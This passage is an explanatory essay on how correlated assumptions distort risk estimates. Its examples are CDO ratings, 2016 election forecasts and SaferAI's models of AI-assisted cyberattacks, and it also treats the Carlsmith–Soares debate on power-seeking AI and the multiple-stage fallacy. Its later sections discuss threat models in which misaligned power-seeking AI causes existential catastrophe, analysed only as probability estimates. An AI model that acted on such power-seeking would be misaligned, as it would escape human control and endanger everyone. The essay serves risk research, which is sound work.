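Real AAA-rated CDOs did far worse than their ratings implied. In Fitch's historical data, only 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds had defaulted within ten years. Of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were downgraded to junk. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs of this kind. These downgrades were not themselves defaults, but defaults followed. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had given its AAA-rated CDOs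 a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

### How much of that was correlation?

Neither the simulation alone nor the crash can show how much of a 200-fold error came from misjudging correlation and how much from misjudging the chance of default. When house prices fell across the country, borrowers everywhere defaulted together. A single crash like this looks much the same whether the agencies underestimated how often borrowers default or had the average about right but underestimated how strongly defaults cluster. In the second case, a rare disaster was more likely than their models implied.

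Other evidence suggests that the rating agencies underestimated both the correlation between defaults and the chance of each default. Coval and colleagues describe pools full of mortgages from the same regions and years, which would make defaults more correlated than expected. They also describe borrowers taking out larger mortgages relative to the value of their homes, often with little or no proof of income, which raised the chance of default whatever the correlation was. Investors recovered less from defaulted loans than expected because distressed owners were selling similar assets at the same time. Subprime lending on this scale was so new that the agencies had little history from which to estimate any of these numbers.

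Financial incentives may have made these errors easier to overlook. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products, more than from rating ordinary corporate bonds.

The market reacted to the faulty ratings more abruptly than the rating agencies did. US issuance of structured products fell from a peak of about $100 billion a quarter to less than $5 billion in early 2008. Regulators proposed adding ".SF" to the ratings of structured products so that investors would not confuse an AAA tranche with an AAA company. Coval and colleagues suggest treating that label as a warning.

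### The 2016 presidential election

A US presidential candidate needs a majority of electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins the state. Forecasters therefore estimate the result in each state from polls and simulate the election many times. For each simulation, they must assume how large the polling errors are and whether they go in the same direction in every state.

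The main forecasters of 2016 used many of the same polls and all favoured Hillary Clinton, but their final probabilities differed widely.

| Forecaster | Chance of a Clinton win | Chance of a Trump win |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* (The Upshot) | 85% | 15% |
| *HuffPost* | 98% | 2% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% |

(The Princeton site also published a more cautious 93%, from a version of its model that allowed opinion to drift more.)

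An invented example shows how correlation could produce a spread this wide. Suppose a candidate trails by three points in the polls in each of three states and needs to win all three. The polling error in each state has a standard deviation of five points, so the candidate has about a 27% chance in any one of them. With the same polls and the same accuracy in each state, the chance of winning all three is 2% if the errors are independent and 27% if they are identical. It is 11% if the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of four points and each state's own part has one of three.

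Even when forecasters all include a shared error, the size they assume for it affects their forecasts. When a forecaster combines many polls from many states, the independent errors largely cancel out, but the shared error remains. A candidate with a two-point lead in the state that will decide the election has a 99.4% chance of winning if the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but a 69% chance if the standard deviation is 4 points.

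Something close to this seems to have happened at Princeton. Sam Wang, the neuroscientist who ran the site, wrote after the election that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five, and that this explained most of the gap between his 99% and the lower figures elsewhere. Underestimated correlation may not explain every gap in the table, however. The Upshot also allowed for states' polls to miss together and still gave Clinton 85%. FiveThirtyEight, which Silver founded, had other reasons for caution, including an unusually large number of undecided voters and a formula that assigned a higher probability to extreme polling errors.

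The polling errors of 2016 were correlated across states. Clinton led by about four to five points in the final polling averages for Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania but lost each by less than one point. The national polls were off by only a point or two, so the shared error was concentrated in states with many white voters who had not been to college. A model in which polls could only miss by the same amount everywhere would not have captured this. A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research reported in 2017 that many state pollsters had interviewed too many college graduates without correcting for it, and that voters who decided late had favoured Trump in the decisive states. Both would make polls in similar states miss in the same direction.

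FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning and *HuffPost* gave him 2%, so his victory favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast by about 14 to 1. That is substantial evidence against *HuffPost*'s forecast, but it doesn't show that 29% was correct. A forecaster who had given Trump 60% for bad reasons would have scored better. The 50 state results add less evidence than 50 independent results would, because the forecast errors were correlated across states.

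After 2016, more state pollsters began to correct their samples for education, and forecasters paid closer attention to which states were likely to have similar polling errors. For the 2020 election, Andrew Gelman, Merlin Heidemanns and G. Elliott Morris built a model for *The Economist* that estimated the correlation between states from their demographics and past votes, and allowed for polling errors shared by similar states. Gelman also examined FiveThirtyEight's 2020 simulations and found that the results in some pairs of states, such as Washington and Mississippi, tended to move in opposite directions. He suspected that FiveThirtyEight's modelers had weakened the correlations between states by adding so much separate uncertainty to each one.

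*The Economist* gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning in 2020, and FiveThirtyEight gave him 89%. He won, but the polls had overestimated his national lead by about four points, a larger error than in 2016 and in the same direction. Few people called the forecasts a failure, mainly because Biden's lead in the polls was large enough that he won despite the error.

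## How is a model with correlated assumptions built?

Election forecasters can use past elections to estimate how polling errors move together across states. For a catastrophe that has never happened, modelers have to estimate the correlations by judgment. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk instead assume that their parameters are independent, rarely with good reason.

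To include correlations, a modeler usually specifies the outcome first, then the premises, then the connections between the premises, and finally the numbers. For example, the staff of a remote clinic might want to know how likely the clinic is to lose all power tomorrow night.

### From the outcome to the diagram

The modeler first defines the outcome and sets a deadline. "The clinic will have power trouble" is too vague, because two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it counted. "At some point between 6 pm and 6 am tomorrow, the clinic will have no power from the grid or its generator" leaves much less room for argument. The premises need the same deadline. Carlsmith's six premises all use 2070, and someone who answered them with 2040 in mind would be making a different forecast.

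The next step is to list the premises. The clinic loses power only if the grid fails and the generator is out of order. The wording of these premises must not overlap. If the generator premise were "the generator leaves the clinic in the dark", it would already include the grid failure, and multiplying the two marginal probabilities would count that failure twice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they modeled AI-assisted hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. An attacker's skill at evading defences partly determines whether the malware runs, so in some of their models they dropped evasion as a separate step or gave it a probability of 100%.

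The modeler then draws an influence diagram, with a node for each premise and an arrow from each premise to those it directly affects. A missing arrow between two premises means the modeler assumes that neither directly affects the other, so any correlation between them has to come through other nodes.

At the clinic, a storm could bring down the power line and also flood the generator shed. An arrow between the grid and the generator would be misleading, since neither breaks the other. The modeler can find shared causes by asking what single discovery would change several estimates at once. In AI risk, an obvious candidate is how capable AI systems become. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

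Suppose there is a 20% chance of a storm, and that the grid and the generator fail independently once we know whether there is one.

| | Storm | No storm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid fails | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Generator is out of order | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Both | 18% | 0.5% | 4% |

The clinic has a 4% chance of losing all power. Multiplying the overall figures for the grid and the generator would give 2%.

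### How many numbers the model needs

Six yes-or-no premises have 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of answers. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 100%, so a modeler needs to estimate only 63 of them. In general, n premises require 2ⁿ − 1 estimates, so ten premises require 1,023. No expert can judge that many, so modelers either assume something about how the premises are related or answer fewer questions.

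| What the modeler supplies or assumes | Numbers for six premises | Numbers for ten premises |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for every combination | 63 | 1,023 |
| A probability for each premise, and its effect on each of the others | 36 | 100 |
| A probability for each premise, and a correlation for each pair | 21 | 55 |
| One yes-or-no shared cause that explains all the correlation | 13 | 21 |
| A chain in which each premise depends only on the one before it | 11 | 19 |
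| Only the conditional probabilities that the chain rule multiplies | 6 | 10 |

Carlsmith's model, in the bottom row, needs only six probabilities because it stops at the first false premise. Those six are enough to calculate his 5%, but he would have to estimate more probabilities to find how likely premise 5 would be if premise 3 were false.

Adding correlations can also make a model worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that the new parameters may be too uncertain to be worth including. At the workshop that led to their paper, participants doubted that very detailed models were worth building with such poor data. A model with fewer nodes leaves out real connections, but people can examine every number in it.

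### Asking, checking and simulating

Experts supply most of the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues criticise public estimates of AI risk for covering whatever is easy to measure rather than what the scenario's causal steps require. Each question to an expert should state its condition, as in "Suppose a storm has hit. How likely is the generator to be out of order?" It helps to choose the condition that makes the question easier for the expert to answer. An engineer may know how often the generator fails in storms but not what share of its failures happen in storms.

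*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is designed to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then says how likely the true value is to lie within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate everything again.

Some modelers think that even a best guess is too precise. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) has assessors choose from coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. Bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they are multiplied. If each of three conditional probabilities could lie anywhere in a band that spans a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a range that spans a factor of 1,000.

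The answers then need a coherence check, because people often give probabilities that can't all be true. Suppose an expert says the generator has a 10% chance of being out of order overall, 40% if the grid fails and 10% if it doesn't. If the grid has a 20% chance of failing, the last two figures imply an overall chance of 16% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%), not 10%, so at least one answer has to change. Asking for both P(B | A) and P(A | B) provides another check, because P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(B) × P(A | B).

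The last step is to run the model, often by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws. Rating agencies and election forecasters also use this method. For the clinic, each run would randomly draw whether there is a storm, then use the matching column of the table to draw whether the grid and the generator fail. With 10,000 runs, the answer would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of 4%. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not occur in any of those runs, so estimating the chance of rare events requires far more runs or an exact calculation.

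A model this small doesn't need simulation, since the arithmetic takes one line. Simulation becomes useful when the inputs are ranges instead of single numbers, or when the model includes quantities such as costs.

### Four ways to encode dependence

Another way to make the clinic's premises depend on each other is to replace the storm node with an arrow from the grid to the generator. In a Bayesian network, the generator's conditional probability table would then give it a 20% chance of failing if the grid fails and a 7.5% chance if the grid holds. The chance of losing all power is still 4%.

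The arrow now represents only a correlation, not a causal effect. That is fine for forecasting, but it would mislead an electrician who switches off the grid supply for repairs. The electrician would conclude from the table that the generator had become twice as likely to fail, even though switching off the supply doesn't affect the weather.

Conditional probability tables also grow fast. A premise with five yes-or-no causes needs a table with 32 rows, and many of those rows will describe combinations that nobody has seen. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. It therefore can't directly represent how cyberattacks lead companies to improve their defences, which then changes the attacks. A modeler can get around this by giving each year its own nodes, so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences, but the model then needs many more probabilities.

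An explicit node for the shared cause avoids the electrician's mistake and lets the clinic update its forecast as soon as it hears the weather report. But this approach assumes that the cause explains all of the correlation, which may be wrong. Suppose half of all storms are severe. The grid fails in 90% of severe storms and 30% of mild ones, and the generator fails in 50% and 10%. The average failure rates across all storms are still 60% and 30%, so the original table doesn't show the problem. However, the chance of losing all power is 5.2% instead of 4%, because severe storms tend to disable both. In an AI model, a node such as "alignment is hard" could hide the same problem, since alignment could be hard to many different degrees.

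A copula can represent dependence without anyone naming its cause. Its main attraction, as Perrier (2025) explains in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, is that the modeler can choose the individual probabilities and the dependence between them separately. His example is a delivery business that replaces human warehouse pickers with AI-driven robots. The modeler can change the distribution of picking times and keep the old dependence between picking and delivery, or change the dependence too if the robots seem likely to affect it.

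The Gaussian copula that the rating agencies applied to loans would also work for the clinic. The grid would fail when its random number fell in the lowest 20% of the bell curve, and the generator would fail when its number fell in the lowest 10%. A correlation of 0.34 between the two numbers produces the 4% chance that both fail. Few experts have an opinion about this kind of correlation, so the modeler usually has to derive it from another estimate.

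The choice of copula matters too, especially for rare events. Suppose two premises each have a probability of 10%, and if one is true, the other has a 53% chance of being true. A Gaussian copula can match these figures, and so can a Clayton copula, another common type. But if the modeler applies the same copulas, unchanged, to premises that each have a probability of 0.1%, the 53% becomes 22% with the Gaussian and 50% with the Clayton. The modeler therefore can't tell from evidence about fairly common events which copula to use for a catastrophe.

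Forecasters developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s for events that influence one another. In the version that Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published in 1968, experts give each event an initial probability and fill in a matrix showing how much each event would raise or lower the probability of every other. A computer picks an event at random, determines whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, and repeats these steps until none remain. After many runs, each event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened. Unlike a Bayesian network, the matrix can represent two events that each make the other more likely.

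It is often unclear, though, whether the initial probabilities already take the other events into account. Suppose the clinic enters a 20% chance of failure for the grid and 10% for the generator, and specifies that a grid failure raises the generator's chance to 20%. It enters no effect in the other direction, because a broken generator can't bring down the grid. In a simple version of the method, where only events that happen affect the others, the generator fails in 11% of runs instead of 10%. Both fail in 3% of runs instead of 4%, because the adjustment applies only when the computer decides the grid's outcome before the generator's.

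Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, don't use probabilities. Experts score how strongly one state of affairs promotes or hinders another, typically from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if every state in it receives at least as much support from the rest of the scenario as its alternatives would. The method is good for finding combinations of states that reinforce each other, but it doesn't show how likely they are. If the clinic's experts score a storm as promoting both failures, the only consistent stormy scenario is a night without power, even though that happens in only 18% of storms in the clinic's table.

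Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models of the same risk, built on different assumptions. Results deserve more confidence when the models agree. A difference between results, such as the 4% and 5.2% for the clinic, shows that a structural assumption affects the forecast.

### Mapping the arguments about AI risk

In AI risk, people disagree about which premises belong in the diagram as well as about the numbers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to draw the diagram before estimating the numbers. It builds on an earlier chart by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of some of the main cruxes in the debate. The MTAIR team reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and mapped the main hypotheses and how they bear on each other. Parts of the map cover how AI might reach human level, how suddenly it might advance from there, and whether training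 could give a system goals that nobody intended.

The team planned to turn the map into a quantitative model later by asking experts for probabilities, which the first version of its software could already accept. Without numbers, a map like this can show that two apparently separate arguments depend on the same premise, but not how strong the resulting correlation is.

Drawing such maps by hand is slow. AMTAIR, a later project, uses language models to extract Bayesian networks from written arguments. The software first identifies the claims and the links between them, then the probabilities. A person can check the diagram between the two stages.

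Links between claims are hard to extract from a text. A writer might remark that current methods could make AI safe, but that commercial pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. A human reader understands that the pressure undermines the methods, but the software may record two unconnected claims. In a Bayesian network, a missing connection amounts to an assumption of independence, so the model would miss the correlation. AMTAIR's developer says that these failures often reveal real ambiguities in the text, and that the practical alternative is usually no formal model at all. He may be right, but he describes systematic tests of the software as work still to do, so there is little evidence yet of how often it gets the links right.

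### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, followed the whole procedure and produced numerical estimates. Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for one kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates a year's economic damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

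The team broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 kinds of step, such as getting into a network or stealing data. They decided against mapping every route through a typical company's network because no single network is typical and experts would have had to supply far too many numbers. They included a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, so every included step is a gateway assumption within its scenario.

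The models treat AI capability as a shared cause. An AI system's scores on two sets of test problems are inputs to the other nodes, so a more capable system can raise the chance of success at several steps at once. The two sets are Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 vulnerabilities in real software.

For each step, experts estimated the chance of success given success at the previous step. Murray and colleagues note that this gives the probability of a successful attack but can't answer other questions, such as how likely an attacker who succeeds at one step is to succeed at another. Conditioning only on the previous step is enough if reaching a step means having passed all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues allow the steps to appear in a different order from the one attackers follow, so success at the previous step doesn't guarantee success at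 the ones before it.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one model, of a ransomware attack on a small business. The experts estimated each of its ten factors at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates per person. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, and there were two rounds. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

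For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, which human experts also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts' figures implied a much larger rise in total damage, so the other eight models may understate the risk. Jackson and colleagues also worry about relying on AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems.

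Both groups gave some odd answers. One human expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. The language model sometimes predicted that an AI system able to solve harder problems would help attackers less, even though it had been told that such a system could also solve all the easier problems.

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's ranges, and repeats. This preserves the correlation between an expert's answers.

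With the best AI scores available in October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some of the extreme values that had raised the average, so at least part of the fall is due to the method.

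None of the four main factors drove the increase in every scenario. The most difficult steps in the ransomware model also changed. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network, but with late-2025 AI, spreading was the bigger obstacle. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Even these models leave out much of the correlation. Apart from the shared effect of AI capability, they treat the main factors as independent, although profitable attacks presumably attract more attackers. Suppose there could be either 100 or 300 successful attacks in a year, and the damage per attack could be either $1 million or $3 million, with each value equally likely. The expected total damage is $400 million if the two are independent and $500 million if they always rise and fall together. SaferAI's modelers considered using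 copulas to model such correlations but decided against it, because experts would have had to estimate even more parameters, perhaps badly.

### Would the experts do better without the model?

One critic of SaferAI's models suspects that asking cybersecurity experts directly about annual damage would produce better forecasts than multiplying their answers to dozens of narrow questions. Experts estimating total damage can consider that profits attract attackers and that losses lead companies to improve their security. The model leaves out these reactions, and getting them wrong could affect the forecast more than an error in the probability of any single step.

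SaferAI's modelers say they split the forecast into narrow questions because experts in their workshops found such questions easier to reason about and agree on. They also cite research, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, though they concede that the research may not apply to models like theirs. A single figure for total damage also wouldn't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know when they decide what to protect.

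The critic considers easy agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine. Using only their narrow answers hides that disagreement, since the organisers chose how to combine the steps. The modelers reply that experts who give different totals may be picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions help them all picture the same one.

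The critic seems right about hidden disagreement, and the point applies to any model whose builders ask experts for numbers but not for opinions on the diagram. But direct estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. An expert who gives a total also combines factors somehow, and nobody else can check whether that expert has allowed for the correlations. SaferAI's modelers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where the model is unrealistic, but so far they have lacked the time and money. They also haven't yet compared the models' results with records of real attacks.

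## Does splitting a risk into many steps bias the estimate?

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps usually gives a small number, and some critics think it is usually too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, named this mistake in *The multiple stage fallacy* (2016). He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", referring to psychological research that seems to point the other way. That research finds that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

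### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's main example is election forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia version of the argument, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass, from an early free-for-all through Iowa and New Hampshire to the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

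By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets implied 75%. A low initial estimate may still have been reasonable, as *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes, because the nomination surprised many people. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two.

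An invented example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, who would pass each stage with a probability of 90%, and that otherwise he would pass each with a probability of 45%. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is about 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 6%, not 1.6%. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 59%, not 25%, because by then he is probably the strong candidate. (The markets in March also had seven months of polls and results that Silver lacked, so the whole gap between 25% and 75% isn't necessarily his error.)

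This failure to update on earlier premises makes the result too low whenever, as here, the premises are positively correlated.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can also bias the result. Someone who wants to sound open-minded may write 85% where 95% would be right. That hardly matters for one premise, but over six it cuts the product from 74% to 38%. A motivated skeptic could exploit this by adding more stages that are almost certain. When the right probabilities are low, the bias runs the other way. If six premises should each get 10%, the product is one in a million, and writing 20% for each makes the forecast 64 times too high.

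The modeler may also treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. Joe Biden lost both Iowa and New Hampshire in 2020 and still won the Democratic nomination. In such cases, the product may be an accurate probability for one route to the outcome but far too low for the outcome itself.

The chain rule itself is exact, but *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers in practice. Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own model of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replies that he wanted cryonics to work, chose a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had cleared it. He thinks that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long or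 difficult a project will be. Yudkowsky picked his two examples because they looked wrong, so they can't show how often the method fails.

### Three steps or six?

Carlsmith warns of the same dangers in his own report. Readers may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer argument gets a lower total probability. Catastrophe could also happen even if a premise is false. But he also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

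The conditions are easy to lose when premises are restated. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. This does no harm in his paper, because he disputes the reasons for believing the premises and doesn't multiply probabilities. But a reader who assigned probabilities to Thorstad's list and multiplied them would make the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

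To test whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith reduced his argument from six premises to three. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible to build, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects. He then gave off-the-cuff probabilities for the six-premise version of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy himself.

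Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects the number of steps. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. But if the number of steps mostly determined his estimate, using three steps instead of six should have raised it about eightfold, and it fell slightly. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

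*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous health economist, provides another comparison through a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow asked them for six conditional probabilities similar to Carlsmith's, and also asked directly how likely an out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) was to cause a catastrophe if someone built one.

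| Source of the estimate | Direct answer or three steps | Six steps multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4.6% (three steps) | 5.1% |
| Soares | 77% (three steps) | 69% |
| Froolow's 42 respondents | 23.2% (direct) | 18.7% |
| The 14 experts among them | 39.1% (direct) | 29.6% |

Using more steps lowered three of the four estimates, by between a tenth and a quarter. Soares's 77% is about 15 times Carlsmith's 5%, so the number of steps can explain very little of their disagreement. The comparison may understate the effect, because the same people gave both sets of answers and could have adjusted them to agree. It may also overstate the effect, because multiplying the survey's average answers can hide a correlation between the steps.

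Soares has a better argument about correlation. If the future passes through the first two stages on a list, he argues, some underlying force is probably pushing it through the rest, so the later probabilities should become extreme. Carlsmith agrees, and suggests that the force might be very fast AI progress, general incompetence in how civilization responds, or Yudkowsky being right about AI. He would rather state such a force as a separate premise than leave it implicit in the others.

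Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but not kill everyone, so premise 4 would rarely be true without premise 5 being true as well. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering a higher figure for premise 5 for this kind of reason.

The number of steps may matter less than which outcome the modeler divides into steps. Carlsmith also reworded his argument positively, asking at each step how likely things were to go well. Soares objects that this changes nothing, since one piece of good luck would still prevent the catastrophe. He offers a different positive argument, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers approach it seriously and competently (60%). Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster. The numbers aren't Soares's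 own estimates, but they look as moderate as Carlsmith's.

Someone who finds both sets of numbers plausible has to accept either that most of the danger comes from routes outside Carlsmith's six premises, or that humanity could survive even if not all three of Soares's conditions are met. Carlsmith chooses the second. He points out that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. Building both arguments is a useful check because a modeler who builds only one can easily miss this choice.

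### When people overestimate conjunctions

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. One bet paid out if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another paid out if seven draws in a row from a 90% red bag were red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%.

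They made the opposite mistake with a disjunctive bet, which paid out if at least one of seven draws from a bag that was only 10% red came up red. This bet had a 52% chance of winning, but most people preferred the 50% bet. The differences in probability are so small that these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained the results in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough for the other six draws. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people will also tend to underestimate the risk of failure in a system such as a reactor, where any one of many parts can cause a failure.

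A plausible story can make the error worse. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, and described the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves.

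A related effect appears when people list the different ways something can happen. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people, including experienced mechanics, why a car might fail to start. When the list named only the battery, the fuel system and the engine, people gave a 22% chance that the cause was something else. When the list divided "something else" into specific faults, such as the ignition and the starter, the total for those causes rose to 44%. The mechanics knew that ignitions fail, but they gave this too little weight until they saw it written down.

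In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results: people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In one of their experiments, people estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the total was 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so the extra detail made the estimate more accurate. But dividing up unnatural causes raised their total from 32% to 53%, which was further from the truth. In later experiments, naming unusual examples sometimes lowered the total.

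These results don't contradict Yudkowsky, because they concern different tasks. A forecaster who judges a long scenario as a whole is likely to overestimate its probability, especially if it makes a good story. Estimating each step and multiplying removes that error, but the forecaster may then forget to condition each estimate on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith's readers can make this mistake because his premises are correlated, unlike the independent draws in Bar-Hillel's experiment.

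Dividing an outcome into alternative routes also biases the estimate, because each route the modeler names gets some extra probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone could make an event look likely by listing many routes and slightly overestimating the probability of each. The fault-tree experiment shows that, conversely, people give too little weight to any route the modeler leaves out.

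The gap between 23.2% and 18.7% in Froolow's survey could mean that respondents overestimated the probability of the whole scenario or underestimated the probabilities of the later steps. Nothing in the survey can show which.

### Does uncertainty about the probabilities make the risk lower?

Froolow collected those answers to make a different argument, that uncertainty about the premises' probabilities makes a low risk much more likely than the usual estimates suggest. Carlsmith gives each premise a single probability, but nobody knows what those probabilities should be.

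The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. For each of the six questions, a computer picks a respondent at random and takes their answer. It then multiplies the six answers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

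The results are lopsided because a low answer reduces the product by more than a high answer can make up for. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that even if it is 100%.

In 2023 the team that built the Analytica software version of Carlsmith's model examined this argument. They replaced each of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a range that had the same median. Each range was a bell curve on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every probability between 0 and 100%. As they widened the ranges, the median forecast fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean forecast fell only slightly, and it would not have changed at all if they had held each range's mean fixed instead of its median.

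The forecast should be the mean. Suppose each of two premises has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If the two are independent, the product is 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 1% the remaining quarter. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, which is what a forecaster would get by giving each premise 50%. If many unrelated risks fitted this description, about 25% would end in disaster, so anyone who bet at odds based on the median would lose money.

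The team's formula for the mean follows from the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let x be the probability that a better-informed forecaster would give the first premise, and y the probability that the same forecaster would give the second if the first is true. E[x] means the average of x over everything it might turn out to be. Then:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])]

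Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y] − E[x]E[y] + E[x]E[y]. Two of the terms cancel, which leaves:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however uncertain each one is. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't raise or lower the forecast.

The team confirmed the point by considering survival instead of catastrophe. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, widening the ranges for their probabilities lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk of catastrophe. The same widening lowers the median risk when catastrophe is the outcome that requires every step, so the direction of the shift depends on which outcome the model splits into steps.

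### What positive covariance adds

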